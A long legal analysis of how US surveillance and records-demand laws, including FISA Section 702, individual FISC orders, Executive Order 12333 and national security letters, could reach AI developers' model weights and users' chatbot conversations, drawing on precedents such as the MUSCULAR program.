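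Pfefferkorn cautions against reading too much into the OpenAI warrant. The agent, based in Portland, Maine, may have copied the wording from a standard form for email warrants without consulting anyone in Washington. An affidavit also shows only what one party thinks the law is. Both warrants came from criminal investigations, and neither involved FISA.

Pfefferkorn concludes that under the 1986 law, police need a warrant to read a person's conversations with a chatbot, and OpenAI's policy is to require one or its equivalent before it discloses what users have written. But the provider classification behind that conclusion also makes an AI company eligible for Section 702 directives, which the government can use to collect a foreign target's conversations without a warrant. To resist a directive, the company would have to argue that it is not a provider, and winning would weaken its users'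 protection against ordinary police demands.

No published opinion of the FISC or the FISCR decides whether an AI company is a covered provider. As Pfefferkorn notes, chatbots gained enormous numbers of users before courts could apply the older definitions to them. Based on the statutory text, a court would probably find that a company that offers a public chatbot is a provider of a remote computing service. An AI company may already have received a directive and complied, but the public would be unlikely to know.

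The transition rule keeps existing directives in force after the lapse of Section 702, but it is less clear that the government can now serve a company its first directive. The government could argue that the yearly authorization also survives, and that the power to issue directives survives with it. The company could answer that the sunset clause repealed both that power and the definition of a provider.

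### What a directive would mean for the weights

If a court decides that AI developers are covered, a developer would have to help collect a target's communications, but its own property would be no easier to take than before. The definition of a provider determines who must help, while what the government may collect depends on the target and the selector. A phone company, for example, may have to hand over a target's calls, but that does not entitle the government to a copy of the software that runs its switches.

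For a developer, the most likely case is a directive targeting a foreign official who uses its chatbot from abroad. The directive would cover the official's conversations with the model and any uploaded documents, but not the weights, which the developer does not keep in the official's account. In the 2022 case, the government used a directive to seek help with particular selectors, and a developer's weights are not tied to any customer's selector.

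The answer is less clear for customized models. Some developers let customers train a version of a model on their own data, and may store the result as a separate file of adjustments linked to the customer's account. This file is of little use without the underlying model. If the customer is a target, the government could plausibly argue that the file is part of what the target keeps with the provider. The same argument would be weak for the underlying model, because the developer made it and many other customers share it.

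If the government did use a directive to demand the weights themselves, the developer could petition the FISC, which can modify or set aside a directive that "does not meet the requirements" of Section 702. In the 2022 case, the court ruled within 30 days of assigning the petition to a judge, and the unnamed company won even though the government said it badly needed the help.

The cloud company that stores the weights, by contrast, is almost by definition a covered provider, because class C describes companies that rent out storage and processing. It holds the weights as a customer's files rather than its own property, so only the rule against targeting US companies protects the developer here.

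The operator of a data center may not be able to open its customers' files. Class E matters most for companies like this, and so does a danger that Goitein described to the Senate. Many businesses in the new class can't isolate one person's messages, so their only way to comply may be to let NSA staff use the equipment. The agency would then be "on the 'honor system'" to keep only what belongs to valid targets. Goitein was concerned about Americans' messages, but a developer's files could be exposed in the same way. If the same disks held a target's messages and a US developer's model, people with access to the disks might be able to copy either. Copying the model would be illegal, but the developer would probably not find out.

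Both reform proposals address this kind of access. The Senate bill would have the FISC supervise demands for technical assistance. The Biggs amendment would require the government to give the court a summary of the equipment involved, the nature of the access and the help it wants from the company before it starts collecting under a class E directive.

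## Court orders against a named target: electronic surveillance and physical search

The government can target an American company with an individual order from the FISC, but it could never do so under Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress declared in 2024 that an agency must get an individual order based on probable cause before targeting a US person under FISA. Title I of FISA provides these orders for electronic surveillance and Title III for physical searches. Both titles remain in force because the June 2026 repeal removed only Title VII. The orders permit more intrusive collection than a Section 702 directive, including secret entry into buildings, but the government has to show much more about its target.

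### The surveillance application

The Attorney General or a top deputy must approve a Title I application before it goes to a single FISC judge. 50 U.S.C. § 1804 lists thirteen things an application may have to contain. The most important are the sworn facts that tie a specific target, and each account or place to be monitored, to a foreign power or its agent. The application must also include minimization procedures and state whether agents will have to enter a building to set up the surveillance.

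A senior official, such as the Director of the FBI or the Secretary of Defense, then certifies that the information is foreign intelligence information and that obtaining it is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. Until 2001, obtaining it had to be "the purpose". Donohue describes how that change and a 2002 ruling by the FISCR removed the barrier between intelligence officers and criminal investigators in the Justice Department. The FBI can now seek a FISA order against someone it also hopes to prosecute.

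The official must also certify, with reasons, that normal investigative techniques cannot reasonably obtain the information. An agency that wanted an American company's model would find this awkward to certify, because it could ask the company for the files or buy access to the running model.

Congress tightened the procedure in 2024. The applicant must now disclose any known information that might undermine the case for the order. If the target is American, the applicant must also summarize the investigative techniques already tried.

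Under 50 U.S.C. § 1805, the judge "shall" issue the order after finding probable cause on both the target and the facility, adequate minimization procedures, and a complete application. If the target is American, the judge also checks that the certifications are not "clearly erroneous", a lenient test. The judge may not treat an American as a foreign power or agent solely because of activities protected by the First Amendment. An AI company therefore does not become a target just by publishing research with foreign co-authors or lobbying against export controls.

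If an agency applied for an order naming a California developer as the target so that it could study the company's newest model, the application would fail. The company works for itself and its shareholders, and the agency would have no facts to show that it is an agent of a foreign power. Precise descriptions of the servers and files and careful rules for handling them would not change this, nor would the government's need for the information, however great. A House committee's 1978 report on the bill, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, described the result for a citizen who is not an agent of a foreign power as "an absolute prohibition of surveillance".

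### Information that is not a communication

Stored weights can be the object of "electronic surveillance" under FISA even if they are not communications. The statute defines the term in four ways (50 U.S.C. § 1801(f)). Three definitions deal with wire or radio communications. The fourth covers the use of a surveillance device in the United States "to acquire information, other than from a wire or radio communication", where a person reasonably expects privacy and the police would need a warrant. A hidden microphone or camera is the obvious example.

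Software that agents secretly install on a developer's server to read its files would fit this definition well. FISA defines a wire communication as one traveling over a common carrier's line, such as a phone company's. A file stored on a disk is not traveling, and a file moving between machines on a company's private network is not on a common carrier's line, so in both cases the software would acquire information from something other than a wire communication. The developer plainly expects privacy, and the police would need a warrant to copy the file without the developer's consent.

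The only doubtful part of the definition is its requirement that the device be installed or used "for monitoring". A program that watches a folder for weeks clearly meets it, but one that copies a single file and then deletes itself may not. In that case, the government could seek a physical search order instead.

The breadth of the fourth definition also protects the developer, because the definitions determine when the government needs an order. The 1978 House report explains that FISA's procedures were to be the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence. Since copying weights with a hidden device is electronic surveillance, an agency has to satisfy a judge that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. If it were not, the agency could argue that FISA did not restrict the copying.

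### Physical search orders

FISA did not originally cover physical searches. Donohue recounts that in 1980 the Justice Department began asking the FISC to approve searches of personal property, and that the court approved them without written opinions. In 1981 the department, now under President Reagan, filed an application with a memorandum arguing that the court had no power to grant it. The court agreed, which left the executive branch to search on its own claimed authority.

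That arrangement lasted until 1994, when the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. The Attorney General had approved a search of Ames's home without a warrant. Ames pleaded guilty before a court could rule on the search's legality, but the Clinton administration was worried enough about it to ask Congress for a statute. The search provisions therefore came from a case much like the one AI developers now fear, in which a trusted insider works for a foreign service.

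Section 1821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines a physical search as a physical intrusion into premises or property in the United States that is intended to result in the "seizure, reproduction, inspection, or alteration of information, material, or property". As with surveillance, the definition applies only where a person would reasonably expect privacy and the police would ordinarily need a warrant. It includes examining the inside of property "by technical means", language the government could cite if its agents copied a disk without opening the machine.

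These words easily cover a weights file. The file is information, the drive that holds it is property, and copying it is reproduction even if the original never leaves the building. Unlike Section 702, the search provisions do not require an account, a selector or a message. Any defense a developer has must therefore rest on something other than limits on what agents may take.

An application for a physical search resembles one for surveillance, with two differences in section 1823 of the U.S. Code. The officer must swear to facts supporting the belief that the premises or property "contains foreign intelligence information". The officer must also show that a foreign power or its agent owns, uses or possesses the property, or is about to, or that the property is in transit to or from one. The judge must find probable cause for this link and for the target's status as a foreign power or its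 agent. The judge need not separately find that the property contains foreign intelligence, only confirm that the officer has sworn to it.

The foreign intelligence requirement might not stop a determined agency. It could argue that a model that can provide expert-level information about pathogens bears on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. For information about a US person, the agency would also have to meet the "necessary" test, but a judge might defer to it on that question.

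The required link to a foreign power is much harder to show. An ordinary US developer owns its weights, uses them and keeps them on its own or rented machines. Because the developer is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one, the judge could not make either finding of probable cause.

### Property that a foreign power uses or is about to receive

The government might try to get around this by naming a different target. Suppose a foreign embassy in Washington subscribes to a US developer's chatbot. The embassy is a foreign power, and it literally uses the developer's servers whenever a diplomat types a question. The government could argue that the servers are therefore property "used" by a foreign power and that it may copy their contents.

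The government's reading fits poorly with the rest of the statute, though it is not absurd as a reading of one word. The application has to state what foreign intelligence the government seeks, and under 50 U.S.C. § 1824 the order has to specify the type of information that agents may copy. The embassy's questions and the model's answers are information about a foreign power, but the weights reveal nothing about what the embassy asked. Minimization procedures must also fit the purpose of the particular search, and copying a whole model to read one customer's conversations would be hard to defend. Accepting the government's reading would also open to search every online service that has a foreign government as a customer. A judge would probably limit the order to the embassy's account.

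A sale to a foreign government is a stronger case. Suppose the developer agrees to supply its model to a foreign defense ministry and ships the weights from California on a set of drives. The ministry is the target, it is indisputably a foreign power, and the drives are in transit to it. What a foreign military is about to acquire relates to national defense, and it would be reasonable to call the model's identity and capabilities necessary to understanding the acquisition. On these facts a FISC judge could approve a search of the drives before they left the country, even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

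This exception to the general protection for US developers is narrow. It covers only the copy in transit, which might be an older or weaker version of the model than the one the developer keeps. If the developer encrypts the drives and sends the key separately, agents could not read the files they copy. It would also be much simpler for the government to ask the developer what it had sold.

### When a company is itself a foreign power

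The case for taking weights from a US company's own servers is strongest when a foreign government runs the company. FISA's sixth kind of foreign power is an entity "directed and controlled" by a foreign government, whether or not either side admits it. The wording matters because an investor can influence a company without directing it.

Suppose a foreign state's sovereign wealth fund owns 8 percent of a US developer and has no seat on the board. The fund can vote its shares, receive financial reports and sell its stake. It can't tell the company what to train, whom to hire or where to store the weights. The company is not a foreign power, and it would not become one even if three such funds from different countries each held 8 percent.

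The statute sets no ownership percentage that establishes control by a foreign government. A 30 percent stake with the right to veto a merger would probably not be enough, since a veto lets an investor block decisions but not make them. A right to appoint the chief executive and most of the board would be strong evidence of control, especially if the state used it to choose the company's projects. A smaller stake might also suffice if the founders secretly took instructions from a foreign ministry. The judge would have to look at who actually gives the orders, and the government would need more than a list of shareholders to show that.

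The fund is very likely a foreign power, either as part of a foreign government or as a body the government openly controls. The FBI could therefore seek an order for an email account the fund uses in New York, and might collect whatever the developer sends its investors, such as board papers or revenue forecasts. A minority investor would not ordinarily receive the weights, so the investment exposes the developer's correspondence much more than its model.

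A US corporation under secret foreign control is a foreign power but still a US person. In an early report on FISA, the Senate Intelligence Committee likewise counted domestic corporations as US persons unless they were openly acknowledged to be under foreign government control.

The government doesn't have to show criminal or similar conduct by a company of this kind, because that requirement is in the definition of an agent of a foreign power, and the company is itself a foreign power. Since 2024 an order against any foreign power can last up to a year, whereas an order against an individual American as an agent can last only 90 days at a time. The company's servers and files would automatically meet the ownership test for a search. The government could copy the weights directly if it explained in its application what foreign intelligence they contained, such as evidence of what the foreign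 state had built on American soil. Minimization would still apply, but it would have little practical effect if the government needed to study the model itself.

A company could also qualify as an agent without being under foreign control. If its leaders knowingly passed weights to a foreign intelligence service in return for money or market access, the company itself would arguably be engaged in secret intelligence gathering, or helping with it. But a single engineer who steals from the company acts against it, and the company does not *knowingly* take part in a theft it would have stopped.

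### Acting without a court order

The Attorney General can authorize some surveillance for up to a year without an order from the FISC. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1802, this power covers only the interception of messages on channels used exclusively among foreign governments and similar bodies, and the collection of "technical intelligence" from premises or property under the "open and exclusive control" of such a body. The Attorney General must swear that there is no substantial likelihood of acquiring a communication to which a US person is a party.

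An embassy's code room fits this description, but a US developer's office or a data center the developer rents from an American cloud company does not. The power also doesn't cover a secretly controlled front company, because the control has to be open.

A similar power for physical searches, in section 1822 of the U.S. Code, is even less useful for obtaining weights. The Attorney General must swear that the search is unlikely to involve a US person's "premises, information, material, or property". Even if a US developer's model ran on a computer inside an embassy, the developer could argue that the weights were its information. If agents copied them anyway, the same 72-hour limit would apply as for surveillance without a court order.

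The certification for surveillance mentions communications involving US persons but not their property, and a stored weights file is hard to call a communication. The government could therefore argue that it may copy the embassy's model with a hidden device, though not through a physical search. That odd result would affect only a copy that the developer had already let a foreign government have.

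### An employee who copies the model for a foreign service

Suppose an engineer at a California developer copies model files for a foreign intelligence service without the company's knowledge. The FBI learns from a source abroad that the service has someone inside the company, then finds payments and coded messages that point to the engineer.

If the engineer is an American citizen, the FBI must meet the stricter definition of an agent. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a federal crime, so the criminal part of that test is easy to meet, but the connection to the foreign service is harder to prove. An engineer who copies the weights to start a rival company, or to publish them, is not an agent of a foreign power, so the FBI would have to investigate that theft with an ordinary criminal warrant.

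The test is easier to meet if the engineer is a foreigner on a work visa. Such an engineer meets it if he or she acts for a foreign power that spies on the United States and the circumstances indicate that he or she may take part in the spying. An order against this engineer could also last a year.

Once a judge accepts that the engineer is an agent, the order can cover property that the engineer owns, uses or possesses, so it could reach the company's systems as well as the engineer's home.

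| Place or system | The engineer's link to it | What agents might find |
|---|---|---|
| Home, phone and personal laptop | Owns or possesses them | Messages to the foreign service, and perhaps model files |
| Portable drive or private cloud account | Owns or uses it | Probably the stolen copy |
| Work laptop and work accounts | Uses them, though the company owns them | Access records, messages and some model files |
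| Shared storage and training servers | Uses them along with many colleagues | The original weights |

The first three rows are straightforward. The work laptop in the third qualifies because the target uses it, whoever paid for it. An innocent developer would be most exposed in the last row. The engineer does use the shared servers, so a very literal judge could allow investigators to search them, but almost everything on them is other people's work. An order tailored to the case would cover the engineer's own folders and the records of which files the engineer opened, copied or sent.

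The government might not need an order for the company's systems. The police don't need a warrant to search a computer when its owner validly consents, so a search with the developer's consent would fall outside FISA's definition. A developer that had just learned of a spy on its staff would have good reason to cooperate. The FBI might still prefer an order if it suspected that the engineer had accomplices in management, or feared that news of the investigation would leak.

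### Weights copied as a by-product

The FBI could easily end up with a complete copy of the weights. When agents secretly examine a suspect's drive, the practical method is to copy the whole drive and return it before the suspect notices, which would also copy the stolen model if it is there. Surveillance could have the same result if the engineer uploads the files to a foreign server while the FBI is recording all traffic on the connection.

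The order might also let FBI agents interfere with the stolen copy. A physical search includes the "alteration" of information, and an order must specify what agents may alter. With that permission, they could damage the files so that the model no longer worked, leave the drive for the engineer to deliver to the foreign service, and continue to watch who came to collect it.

If the engineer were about to board a flight with the drive, the Attorney General could authorize a search first and apply to the FISC within seven days. The Attorney General would still need the same facts about the target. If the judge then refused the order, the government could not use or disclose information about the developer from the search without the developer's consent, except to deal with a threat of death or serious injury.

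Minimization matters most in this part of the case because the developer is an American company that nobody suspects and the weights are among its most valuable secrets. The FBI needs to know which model the foreign service obtained, how complete the copy was, and when it was stolen. It could establish much of this without running the model, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the stolen file with that of the developer's original.

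The government would, however, have a good argument for keeping the copy. Minimization procedures let agencies keep evidence of a crime, and the stolen file is the best evidence of the theft. A prosecutor might want it for years, until the trial and any appeals were over. Reasonable procedures would require agencies to store the file encrypted, restrict access to people working on the case, and return or destroy it afterward. The statute does not specify these steps, so the developer would depend on procedures it had probably never seen.

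Using the copy as a working model is harder to justify. Under section 1825, agencies may use information about a US person from a physical search only as the minimization procedures allow. Running the model to translate documents or write software is unrelated to catching a spy. An agency could make a better case for a limited test of what the foreign service could now do with the model, but it would still have to explain why it couldn't ask the developer, which knows the model best and would want the damage assessed.

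The developer would have trouble enforcing these limits. If the Attorney General decides that secrecy is no longer necessary, an American whose home was searched must receive notice and a list of what agents copied. This rule does not cover offices or servers, so the engineer might receive a list that included the company's weights while the company received nothing. If the case went to court, the government's required advance notice would also go to the engineer, as the accused. If the company did discover misuse, it could sue the people responsible under 50 U.S.C. § 1828, which lets the victim of an unlawful search or disclosure recover actual losses. Those losses could be very large for a leading model.

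Agents must promptly report to the FISC on the circumstances and results of a physical search. The judge may later review how they handled information about Americans, but the statute does not require this review. A judge who read that agents had copied several terabytes of an American company's property could ask what happened to it.

Targeting an insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service is the most plausible way for individual FISA orders to give the government a US developer's weights. Foreign services have an obvious motive to recruit such a person, and the orders would not depend on a strained reading of the statute. The other possibilities require a developer that is secretly under foreign control or one that sends its weights to a foreign government.

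It would still be a poor way for an agency to acquire a model on purpose, because the agency would have to wait for a spy and would get only what the spy had copied. The main risk is that the agency might exploit a genuine spy case. Title I and Title III have no counterpart to Section 702's ban on reverse targeting, and foreign intelligence about the spy need only be a significant purpose of the search. An agency that also wanted the model could meet that test honestly. The developer's protection would then depend on how narrowly the judge had described the files that agents could copy and on whether the agency followed its minimization procedures.

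## Copies of the weights held outside the United States

FISA mainly regulates collection inside the United States, so different rules apply when a developer serves its model from a data center in Dublin or Tokyo. Abroad, the intelligence agencies act mostly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order assigns each agency its tasks and limits how it may treat Americans, but it gives no agency the power to compel a company to help. An agency relying on it must collect the data itself, for example by tapping a cable, breaking into a network or recruiting a technician.

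### What the executive order permits

The NSA calls the order its "foundational authority" and says it mainly uses it to collect foreigners' communications that take place wholly outside the United States, but the order covers much more. The Department of Defense's *Executive Order 12333*, which gives the amended text, defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists. Unlike FISA, the order doesn't require the information to relate to defense, security or foreign affairs. An American model that a foreign company runs would probably qualify, because it is part of that company's capabilities.

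The agencies also don't need a particular target. Section 702 collection starts from a selector, but Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that agencies can use Executive Order 12333 to collect in bulk without court supervision. In one program, SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The article also mentions collecting all data passing through a foreign data center, which could include a model file.

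### Sections 703 to 705 and their repeal

Until 2008, the order was also the only limit on wiretapping Americans abroad. *Pixie Dust and Cheney's Assassination Squads* (2009), a national security blog post by emptywheel, quotes a Senate speech by Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, who complained that no statute protected a businesswoman on a work trip or a soldier posted overseas.

Congress then added three sections to FISA. Section 703 covered collection inside the United States that targeted an American abroad, for example through an email provider in California. Section 704 covered other collection against Americans abroad, if the target had a reasonable expectation of privacy and the police would have needed a warrant for the same collection in the United States. Section 705 let a judge issue both kinds of order at once. It also let the Attorney General extend surveillance or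 a search of an American that the FISC had already approved under Title I or Title III to cover that person's time abroad.

Under the U.S. Code, a Section 704 order required a FISC judge to find probable cause that the target was outside the country and was a foreign power, its agent, or its "officer or employee". The last category made the test easier to meet than the one in Title I, because an American who worked openly for a foreign ministry could qualify without any sign of a crime. An order lasted up to 90 days. The judge had no power to review the means of collection, including whether an agency could break into a data center.

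All three sections lapsed with Section 702 on June 12, 2026. Existing orders stayed in force until their own expiry dates, but Section 704 orders last at most 90 days, so the last one expired by about September 10. President Trump had suggested filling the gap with an executive order, but an official told The Washington Times (2026) that none was planned because it would have "serious limitations". The sections would return if Congress restored the whole of Title VII.

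The repeal probably took less protection from US developers than it appears to. Section 704 protected a US person "reasonably believed to be located outside the United States", and a Delaware company with its headquarters in San Francisco is most naturally considered to be in California, wherever it keeps its servers. The section also required collection to stop when the target returned to the United States, which makes sense for a traveler but not for a company with servers in several countries. The repeal more clearly removed protection from a US corporation that operates entirely from London, or from an American engineer who works there.

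### What protects an overseas copy now

One part of FISA still protects a US company's communications abroad. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1801(f)(1), intercepting the wire or radio communications of a known US person who is in the United States counts as electronic surveillance if the agency is intentionally targeting that person, wherever the interception takes place. The NSA would therefore need a Title I order to tap a cable off the Irish coast for a California developer's upload to Dublin, and it could not get one against an ordinary company. But the rule may not cover a company's private cable, which may not count as a common carrier's line, and it does not protect a file already on a disk in Dublin.

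The main protection for that file is section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333. If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause that it is directed against a foreign power or its agent before an agency uses it against a US person abroad. This approval does not involve a judge. According to the Justice Department's *Authority of the Deputy Attorney General Under Executive Order 12333* (2001), the deputy can also give it. The CIA's *OGC University Training Module 6 EO12333 Collection Authority Student Handout* describes the power to approve as the president's own constitutional power, delegated to the Attorney General.

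If the Attorney General applies section 2.5 faithfully, it prevents an agency from taking an ordinary developer's weights, because the developer is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. However, the order doesn't define either term. It also doesn't count a corporation as a US person if a foreign government directs and controls it, even secretly, whereas FISA does count a secretly controlled corporation as one. The order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

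A president can amend the order at any time, and may be able to depart from it without telling the public. In the same speech, Whitehouse disclosed that, under a classified Justice Department opinion, a president who departs from an executive order modifies or waives it rather than violating it. On that view, section 2.5 could stop applying to a particular operation while its published text stayed the same.

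Lawyers could also disagree about whether section 2.5 covers the Dublin server. The words "against a United States person abroad" might refer only to people who are themselves abroad, which would exclude a company based in California. The better reading is that the section does cover the server, because breaking into it is a technique used abroad against its owner. Otherwise an American's property overseas would have less protection while the owner was at home than while the owner was abroad. No published court decision appears to settle the question.

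The Fourth Amendment applies to Americans abroad, but with less force. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that US agents did not need a warrant to search an American's home in Kenya or tap his phones there, though the search had to be reasonable. Before FISA, courts had let presidents order surveillance of foreign powers and their agents without a warrant even inside the United States, according to a declassified paper in the CIA's files. These cases offer little support for searching a company with no tie to a foreign power. A secret search to obtain the company's product would be hard to justify as reasonable, but the developer would have to find out about the search before it could get a ruling.

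The order lets agencies collect, keep and share information about US persons only under their own procedures, which the Attorney General has approved. Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy*, explains that these procedures generally treat information as collected once part of an agency receives it, but not if it merely passes through a system. The procedures should apply to a copy of a US developer's weights, because the weights are information about a US company. But the procedures must allow agencies to keep foreign intelligence about corporations. Just Security reports that agencies generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need.

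People whose writing is in the training data would get less protection than the developer. According to Feldman, ODNI guidance from November 2024 does not treat acquiring a commercial model as collecting its training data. The guidance was written for purchases, but an agency could make the same argument about a model it had copied.

### How the NSA tapped Google's and Yahoo's links

The closest known precedent is the MUSCULAR program, which the *Washington Post* revealed in October 2013 using documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Tico Times carried the story as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying entire flows of data from the cables that connected Google's and Yahoo's data centers around the world. Both companies had bought or leased private cables and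 believed them safe. Google encrypted data traveling over the public internet but not yet over its internal links, and an NSA sketch showed where the company removed the encryption.

GCHQ fed the copied traffic into a buffer that held three to five days of data. NSA software then decoded the companies' internal data formats, and filters kept what the agency wanted and discarded the rest, such as pages gathered by Google's web crawler. The British operators let the NSA supply 100,000 selectors, more than twice as many as were then used in PRISM, the downstream part of Section 702. In the 30 days before January 9, 2013, the program sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters. The records ranged from the names of senders and recipients to text, audio and video.

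The NSA already had a court-approved way to get foreign targets' data from both companies through PRISM. Abroad, it faced looser rules and could presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. The *Post* contrasted this with a 2011 ruling in which the FISC found that the NSA had broken the law by using similar methods, on a much smaller scale, on cables inside the United States.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded that the agency was "not authorized to go into a U.S. company's servers" without a court process. But the story was about cables, and Baldor (2013), in *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers*, observed that Alexander seemed to be talking about PRISM. A later NSA statement, reproduced in emptywheel's *NSA Non-Denial Denial 241,352,052*, denied that the agency used the executive order "to get around the limitations" of FISA, but did not deny that it tapped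 the links. The blog noted that the agency might have relied on some other authority, so the program's legal basis is uncertain. Marc Rotenberg, then head of the privacy group EPIC, told Baldor there was a good argument that the surveillance was unlawful, but accepted that the law protects communications less overseas.

The companies encrypted the links. Google had announced that it was doing so a month before the story appeared. Yahoo had no such plan at the time but announced one in November, as Data Center Knowledge's *Yahoo Will Encrypt All Data Moving Between its Data Centers* reported. The Next Web's *Yahoo fully encrypts traffic between data centers* (2014) reported that Yahoo had finished by March 31, 2014.

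### A US developer's model in a foreign data center

Suppose a California developer runs its model on servers in Ireland that it rents from a US cloud company. The developer sends several terabytes of weights there with each new version, much as Yahoo used to send whole email archives between data centers.

A program like MUSCULAR could probably have captured such a file in 2013. Its buffer held days of traffic, although its filters would probably have discarded the weights unless someone had set the filters to look for a model. If the developer encrypts the transfer today, the agency would also need the keys. The servers would be a better target, because they have to decrypt the weights to run the model. A hacker who broke into the servers would still have to send the file out past any limits on outgoing traffic, but a technician working for the agency might be able to carry it out on a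 drive.

The same operation would be much harder to carry out lawfully. It would target the developer, so on the better reading of section 2.5, the Attorney General would have to make a finding that the facts do not support. The order also requires agencies to use the least intrusive technique feasible against US persons abroad, and an agency has less intrusive ways to use a commercial model. Section 2.7 lets agencies contract with companies in the United States without revealing who the customer is, so an agency could use the model without the developer knowing.

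An agency would have a better legal argument if it picked up the weights unintentionally while copying all traffic on a foreign link to find foreign targets. Section 2.5 might then not apply, because the agency did not direct the technique against the developer. If so, the main limit would be the agency's guidelines on keeping and using the weights.

The developer's position is also weaker if a foreign company holds the copy. An Irish subsidiary, customer or data center operator is not a US person. An agency with a foreign intelligence reason to break into such a company's systems would not need the Attorney General's finding, and might come across the weights there. Unlike Section 702, the order does not expressly ban reverse targeting, though the developer could argue that an operation meant to get its weights was really directed against the developer.

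The NSA could not avoid these limits by asking GCHQ to take the weights, because section 2.12 forbids agencies from asking anyone else to do what the order prohibits. The order does not expressly address weights that a foreign partner obtained on its own initiative and then offered to share. The NSA says its work with partners complies with US law and the laws that apply to the partners.

The recipient of a legal demand, unlike the target of covert collection, knows about it and can challenge it. The executive order does not authorize such demands, so the government would need an order or other process under a statute. Keeping the weights in Ireland would not by itself block the demand. Congress made clear in 2018 that a US provider served with an ordinary warrant must hand over the customer data it controls, wherever it stores that data. Foreign storage would not make the demand easier to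 justify either, because the developer is still a US person. Irish authorities could separately demand the weights from the data center under Irish law, and the US limits on targeting Americans would not bind them.

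## Demands for records: national security letters and business records orders

A US developer's best defense against surveillance and search orders is that it is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. That defense is much weaker against demands for records, because most of them only require the government to show that the records are relevant to an investigation, even if the records concern an American company that nobody suspects. The developer's protection therefore depends on what each statute lets the government demand.

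### The five letter statutes

Five statutes authorize national security letters, and the Justice Department's April 2026 report to Congress covers all of them.

| Statute | Who may receive a letter | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 2709 | Phone companies and electronic communication services | A customer's name, address, length of service and call billing records |
| 12 U.S.C. § 3414 | Financial institutions, a term that here includes casinos and car dealers | A customer's financial records |
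| 15 U.S.C. § 1681u | Credit reporting agencies | A consumer's name, addresses, employers and banks |
| 15 U.S.C. § 1681v | Credit reporting agencies | A full credit report, for terrorism investigations only |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3162 (formerly § 436) | Banks, credit reporting agencies and businesses with travel records | Financial, credit and foreign travel records of a government employee with access to classified information |

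Unlike the others, the last statute is available to agencies other than the FBI and applies only to employees who consented in writing when they received their access.

Of the five statutes, only section 2709 could plausibly apply to a letter addressed to an AI developer itself. The other four apply to companies such as banks and credit reporting agencies, so they could at most expose what those companies know about the developer. A letter to its bank, for example, might reveal how much the developer pays for computing.

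### What a letter to a communications company can ask for

*Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* (18 U.S.C. § 2709) requires a "wire or electronic communication service provider" to comply with a proper request. This wording is narrower than the Section 702 definition because it omits remote computing services, the category that best fits a chatbot company. A developer could therefore argue that section 2709 does not cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to take that position in public, and both say the government can use national security letters to request limited information about a user's identity.

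The FBI Director, a senior official at headquarters or the head of a field office must certify in writing that the information is relevant to an authorized investigation to protect against international terrorism or secret foreign intelligence activity. If the investigation concerns a US person, it cannot be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects.

Before 2001, the FBI could issue a national security letter only if it had specific facts suggesting a link to a foreign power or its agent. In 2001, the Patriot Act replaced that requirement with a relevance test and allowed field offices to sign the letters. Since 2015, each request has had to name a particular person, entity, phone number or account. An American AI developer could be the named entity, so the FBI could ask a phone company for the developer's call records if they were relevant to a spy case.

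The statute lets the FBI request only the customer's name, address, length of service, and billing records for local and long-distance calls. A letter demanding model weights would fail because they are not on this list, however relevant the weights were.

The statute's one loose phrase is "electronic communication transactional records". Subsection (a) requires providers to comply with requests for these records, but subsection (b), which lists what the FBI may request, does not mention them. The FBI has relied on the phrase to ask for much more than the four listed items, so it is the phrase a government lawyer would most likely try to stretch to cover weights.

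### The Justice Department's narrow reading

In 2007 the FBI's general counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind executive agencies, whether the four items were only examples. The FBI argued that "subscriber information" in subsection (a) covered any identifying information about a customer that a company kept for its own business purposes. On that reading, the FBI could use a letter to obtain a customer's date of birth or social security number.

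The Justice Department's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008) rejected the argument and concluded that the list is "exhaustive". Subsection (b) defines what the FBI may request, and nothing in it suggests that the items are only examples. The department also declined to add to section 2709 because it is an exception to the general rule that communications companies may not give the government their customers' records. When Congress wrote the list in 1993, a House committee called the letter "an extraordinary device" and said that new uses were "disfavored".

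According to a footnote, the phrase "transactional records" extends the letters to services other than ordinary telephone service, but only for information parallel to subscriber details and phone bills. That arguably includes the email equivalent of a phone bill. It does not obviously include a company's product, since the government's own lawyers would not let the FBI use a letter to learn a customer's date of birth.

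The opinion was more permissive about phone records, allowing the FBI to request records of individual calls even if the company charges a flat fee and never bills for them separately. This helps investigators trace a suspect's contacts, but it does not help them obtain model weights.

### The letter to Nicholas Merrill

In practice, the FBI had been asking for far more than four items. In February 2004, an agent served a letter on Nicholas Merrill, who ran Calyx, a small company that provided email, file storage and website services. An attachment listed the records the FBI wanted, and the letter forbade him to discuss the demand. He sued anonymously. The FBI withdrew the demand in 2006 but kept fighting for secrecy, according to the ABA Journal.

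In *Decision and Order*, Judge Victor Marrero (2015) lifted the secrecy order on the attachment. He found that the government had no good reason to keep it secret, since other public documents already revealed most of what it contained. The government had tried to hide the last letter of "telephone numbers" after conceding that the public could see "telephone number". The ruling took effect on November 30, 2015, and Merrill published the list. The Intercept's *Scope of Secretive FBI National Security Letters Revealed* (2015) reported that Merrill chose not to name the customer, to protect that person's privacy.

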